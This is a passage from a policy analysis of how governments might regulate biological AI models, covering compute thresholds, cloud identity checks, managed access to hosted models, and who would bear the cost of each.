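The best-known thresholds now in force are much higher, and lawmakers wrote them for general-purpose models such as chatbots. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Training Evo 2 took less than a quarter of that. Evo 2 probably isn't general-purpose under the Act either, since the European Commission's 2025 guidelines use the ability to generate language, images or video as a rough test. Halstead points out that covering specialised biological tools under the Act would take new legislation, although a chatbot with strong biological abilities could already be covered.

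California's law on frontier models (the most advanced general models) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, both set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The House bill covers models that learn from broad data and can do many kinds of task, and it has no separate threshold for biology. Developers would have to manage catastrophic risks, including help with making biological weapons, but only for models above the general threshold. That threshold is 44 times the computing power used to train Evo 2. If the computing power used in the largest biological training runs had grown 3.7-fold a year since Evo 2, it would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about January 2028, but EDEN has already fallen behind that pace.

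The bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold but not lower it, so a lower threshold for biology would need another law. The details may change. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but the full text had not been published by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

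Two other bills would go further, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes rules for frontier models but gives no compute threshold. Both bills would affect models like Evo 2 only if their final definitions included models trained with far less compute than the largest chatbots.

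### Why compute is a weak sign of risk

AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules attached to them, took about 645 times as much compute to train as RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins. Rivera thinks designing new proteins could create more hazards than predicting structures, yet the 2023 rule would have exempted RFdiffusion.

More compute doesn't reliably make a biological model more capable. Rivera looked at 72 models with published results on ProteinGym's mutation tests. GEMME, a lightweight method with only a few simple parameters, came tenth, ahead of some much larger protein language models.

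Moulange and colleagues argue that compute controls suit chatbots because only a few companies can afford to train the best ones. They estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, cost about $63 million, while training RoseTTAFold, which predicts protein structures, cost about $10,000. On H100s at the October 2026 price, training RoseTTAFold would cost about $700. A compute threshold low enough to cover it would also cover a huge number of harmless university projects.

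Fine-tuning creates a similar problem. Training the largest Evo 2 further on a billion letters of DNA takes about 2.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, about 1/400 of the old biology threshold. A rule that counts only the new training would miss almost all fine-tuned models. Adding the base model's compute, as the FRONTIER Act does, would make a 10<sup>23</sup> threshold cover every fine-tuned version of Evo 2, including a student's weekend project. Under the European guidelines for general-purpose models, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the new training uses more than a third of the original compute. This exempts student projects, but also nearly all the other fine-tuning that biologists do.

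A fixed threshold also goes out of date quickly. As methods improve, developers can build equally good models with fewer operations, so increasingly capable models fall below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. Searches for new biological designs already depend on both, and neither counts towards training compute.

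Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI companies rather than individual models. This makes sense for chatbots, but their proposal excludes specialised models, and universities publish most biological models. The FRONTIER Act has a similar limit, because its main duties apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. An amendment that only added a lower compute threshold for biology would still leave out most university laboratories.

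### What a threshold can still do

These objections are much stronger against using compute to decide whether a model is dangerous than against using it to choose which models to examine more closely. A report costs little compared with a $190,000 training run, and few developers would have to write one. An official could then ask which data the developer used, what tests it had run and who would get the weights. Large base models are a sensible place to start because so many people build on them. One review of Evo 2 before its release would have covered a model that users later downloaded more than 100,000 times.

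A reporting rule would still miss small specialised models. Rivera recommends covering these with thresholds based on what a model can do, with the US standards agency's AI centre and outside experts deciding which abilities matter. Such thresholds would require testing, which Halstead warns can be riskier for biological tools than for chatbots. Testers of a chatbot mostly check whether it gives novices information that experts already have, but testing a biological tool might produce new dangerous information, and checking that information could require hazardous experiments. Halstead instead proposes that governments regularly review the published literature on existing tools. This would avoid the danger and put no burden on developers, but officials would learn about a model only after its release.

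A government could combine these methods. Reporting thresholds would cover the few very large models, and controls on the most sensitive data would cover specialised models of any size. The government could use literature reviews to check whether either rule needed changing. It would also help if an agency could raise or lower the threshold. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a common arrangement in which Congress writes a basic definition and an agency updates the technical details. By contrast, an earlier bill with a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold would have required a joint resolution of Congress for any new definition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

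### Identity checks by cloud companies

Most developers without their own cluster rent one, so cloud companies could check who they are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. Moulange and colleagues list 25 measures for biological tools and include "know your customer" checks among the seven most promising.

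A version for biology might begin at 50,000 H100-hours, enough for about 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP at 40% utilisation. Showing identification would be a small burden for a customer spending some $137,000. But the cloud company usually knows only how many GPU-hours it has sold, not whether the customer is training on DNA or English. It would have to ask, and a dishonest customer could lie or split the job between several companies. A model the size of RFdiffusion takes only about 150 GPU-hours to train, so renting that much looks like ordinary use.

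Identity checks are therefore most useful for tracing a large run afterwards and for discouraging people who don't want to give their names. Public supercomputing centres already review each project, so they could add a few biosecurity questions to the application form without creating a new system.

Limits on chip exports are a less targeted way to control computing power, and they have had little visible effect on the largest biological models so far. The United States restricted sales of A100s to China in October 2022. Three months later, xTrimo's developers began training on 768 of them, according to Epoch AI. They may have used chips that were already in the country. Even so, 768 A100s have only about as much computing power as 256 H100s, so rules meant to prevent clusters of tens of thousands of chips would leave plenty for a project like this. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report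 in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some members of Congress now want stricter controls in the year-end defence bill. That push followed a scandal over NVIDIA's sales and has little to do with biology.

### Free hosting for developers who check their users

Funders can also offer computing power as a reward. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation, recommends that funders host models free or at low cost for developers who follow suitable access rules. Under managed access, the checks on a user depend on the tool's risk and on whether the user downloads the model or only sends requests to a hosted copy.

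| Risk level | Example | Who could download the full model | Who could use a hosted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A predictor of whether proteins interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general protein or DNA model that nobody has validated in the laboratory | Identified users with a suitable affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A design tool for one virus commonly used in gene therapy | Identified users with a reason to need it | Identified users with a suitable affiliation |
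| 4, high | A specialised pathogen model validated with new laboratory data | Identified users with a specific project that requires it | Identified users with a reason to need it |

At the lightest level, the host confirms a user's affiliation and their email address or phone number. Users who need a reason for access might also have a video call or show government identification, and the host would look for publications or other links to science. For a specific project, the host would check grant documents or contact a colleague. Carter and Butchello intend these checks as guidance rather than fixed rules.

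Hosting a model allows lighter checks because the developer keeps control of the weights. The developer can see how many requests each user sends, look into unusual patterns and keep any built-in safeguards in place. Hosting also helps biologists who have no GPUs or can't install the software, so a hosted model may reach more people than a fully open one. Hosting is the best part of the proposal because it gives users something in return for the checks.

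Carter and Butchello also point out that a developer can publish a model's code and data but withhold its weights, if few people could afford to repeat the training. This might work for Evo 2, which would cost millions of dollars to retrain, but not for RFdiffusion, which would cost about $400 at the October price. Only the largest models, therefore, need enough computing power to make copying them difficult.

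Level 2 would be a big change from current practice. ESM-2 looks like a level 2 model, or higher given how many laboratories have used it successfully, so people would have to identify themselves before downloading it. Registration takes only a few minutes, but other groups could no longer freely republish the weights or include them in their own open tools. Because so many groups build on ESM-2, even a light restriction would affect a lot of ordinary research.

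The framework draws on six case studies, interviews with 15 other people and a workshop. These are good sources on what developers find practical, but nobody has tested whether the checks would stop someone from misusing a tool.

### The Consortium's objections

Rivera concludes that managed access isn't the right control for current biological tools. Experts haven't agreed on which abilities are dangerous, so developers can't tell which tools to restrict or which users to keep out. Academic groups also can't afford to run a hosted service for years, and few have staff who can judge whether an unfamiliar user is trustworthy.

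The cost of the GPUs is the easiest objection to meet. Two H100s, enough for the largest Evo 2, would cost about $48,000 a year at the October price. That is a lot for one laboratory but very little for a national funder, which could host 20 such models for under $1 million. Free GPUs wouldn't pay for user checks, legal fees, software maintenance or user support, however. At half an hour per check, checking 1,000 users would take one person about three months. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, Turner doubts that the NTI framework will catch on in academic laboratories, partly because of these long-term costs.

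Rivera also objects that a hosted service limits what researchers can do. They usually can't fine-tune the model, combine it with other software or inspect how it works. When Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in 2024, users could submit only ten jobs a day and had to choose small molecules from a fixed list. Even the journal's reviewers didn't get the code, and a group of scientists complained that other teams would waste time and money rebuilding the model.

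Within about a year, MIT researchers and the Chinese company ByteDance had each rebuilt AlphaFold 3 and released an open model, called Boltz-1 and Protenix respectively. Repeating AlphaFold 3's training would cost around $260,000 at the October price, plus the researchers' time. Google's restrictions were partly commercial, so this wasn't a test of a biosecurity policy. But it shows that keeping a useful model closed may delay others only briefly if the training data are public and the training is affordable.

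Rivera agrees with Carter and Butchello more than their conclusions suggest. Rivera wants the Department of Energy's laboratories to expand public computing for developers of biological tools and to be ready to host riskier models under tiered access. The laboratories have experience with classified work, and developers there told Carter and Butchello that the laboratories could host even very large models. They disagree mainly over how many of today's models need restrictions.

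### How many models have safeguards

Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 3.2% of the 1,196 models in its 2026 database, or about 38. More than half of those 38 were frontier language models such as GPT-5.2. Among the other models in the database, only 1.4%, or about 17, had documented safeguards. Most of the 17 had extra training to discourage harmful outputs, and about six were trained on filtered data. Only about 3% of all models had a reported risk assessment or test for dangerous abilities before release.

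Epoch AI had a person check every safeguard its software found, but not every paper where the software found none, so the true figure may be a little higher. The count doesn't measure how well the safeguards work. Most biological models pose little risk and don't need safeguards, so the other 97% of models aren't necessarily dangerous. The low rate of risk assessment is more worrying, because a developer who hasn't assessed a model's risks has no good way to tell whether it needs safeguards.

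This suggests a lighter condition than managed access. A funder could ask all applicants for large allocations to complete a short risk assessment, and require access checks only for the few models in the upper levels. The funder would have to provide a standard form and an expert to answer questions, since developers in the NTI case studies often had to judge the risks with little guidance.

### Who would bear the cost

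Conditions on public computing time affect only the people who depend on it. A university group would have to complete the assessment and perhaps restrict its model, while a drug company with its own cluster could ignore these requirements. Strict conditions could therefore widen the gap between the two without affecting the developers who can train the largest models. A reporting threshold would be fairer in this respect, because it would apply to anyone who trained a model above a certain size, whoever owned the GPUs.

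User checks, like restrictions on pathogen data, can also favour large, established institutions, because scientists elsewhere may lack an institutional email address or a long publication list. People interviewed by Carter and Butchello suggested that a person rather than software should decide difficult cases, and that access should be free or cheap for every legitimate user. This would be fairer, but it would slow the service and make it more expensive to run.

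A risk assessment should add little delay if reviewers read it alongside the scientific proposal. Requiring permission before each release would burden developers much more, particularly during an outbreak or when a rival group is about to publish.

Strict rules could also push work abroad. Moulange and colleagues think this is a greater risk for biological tools than for chatbots, because many countries have capable developers. A group that needs $400 of computing can rent it almost anywhere. Some foreign scientists may avoid a service run by the US government. One person told Carter and Butchello that researchers might fear funding cuts or intimidation if they had to reveal what they were studying. An international organisation or a group of funders from several countries could run the service instead.

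A year's wait for permission might lead a laboratory to move elsewhere, but a two-page form would not. Because there is little evidence that current tools are dangerous, funders should keep conditions light for most models and pay for the checks they require. They can build secure hosting now and reserve the strictest conditions for models shown to have dangerous abilities.
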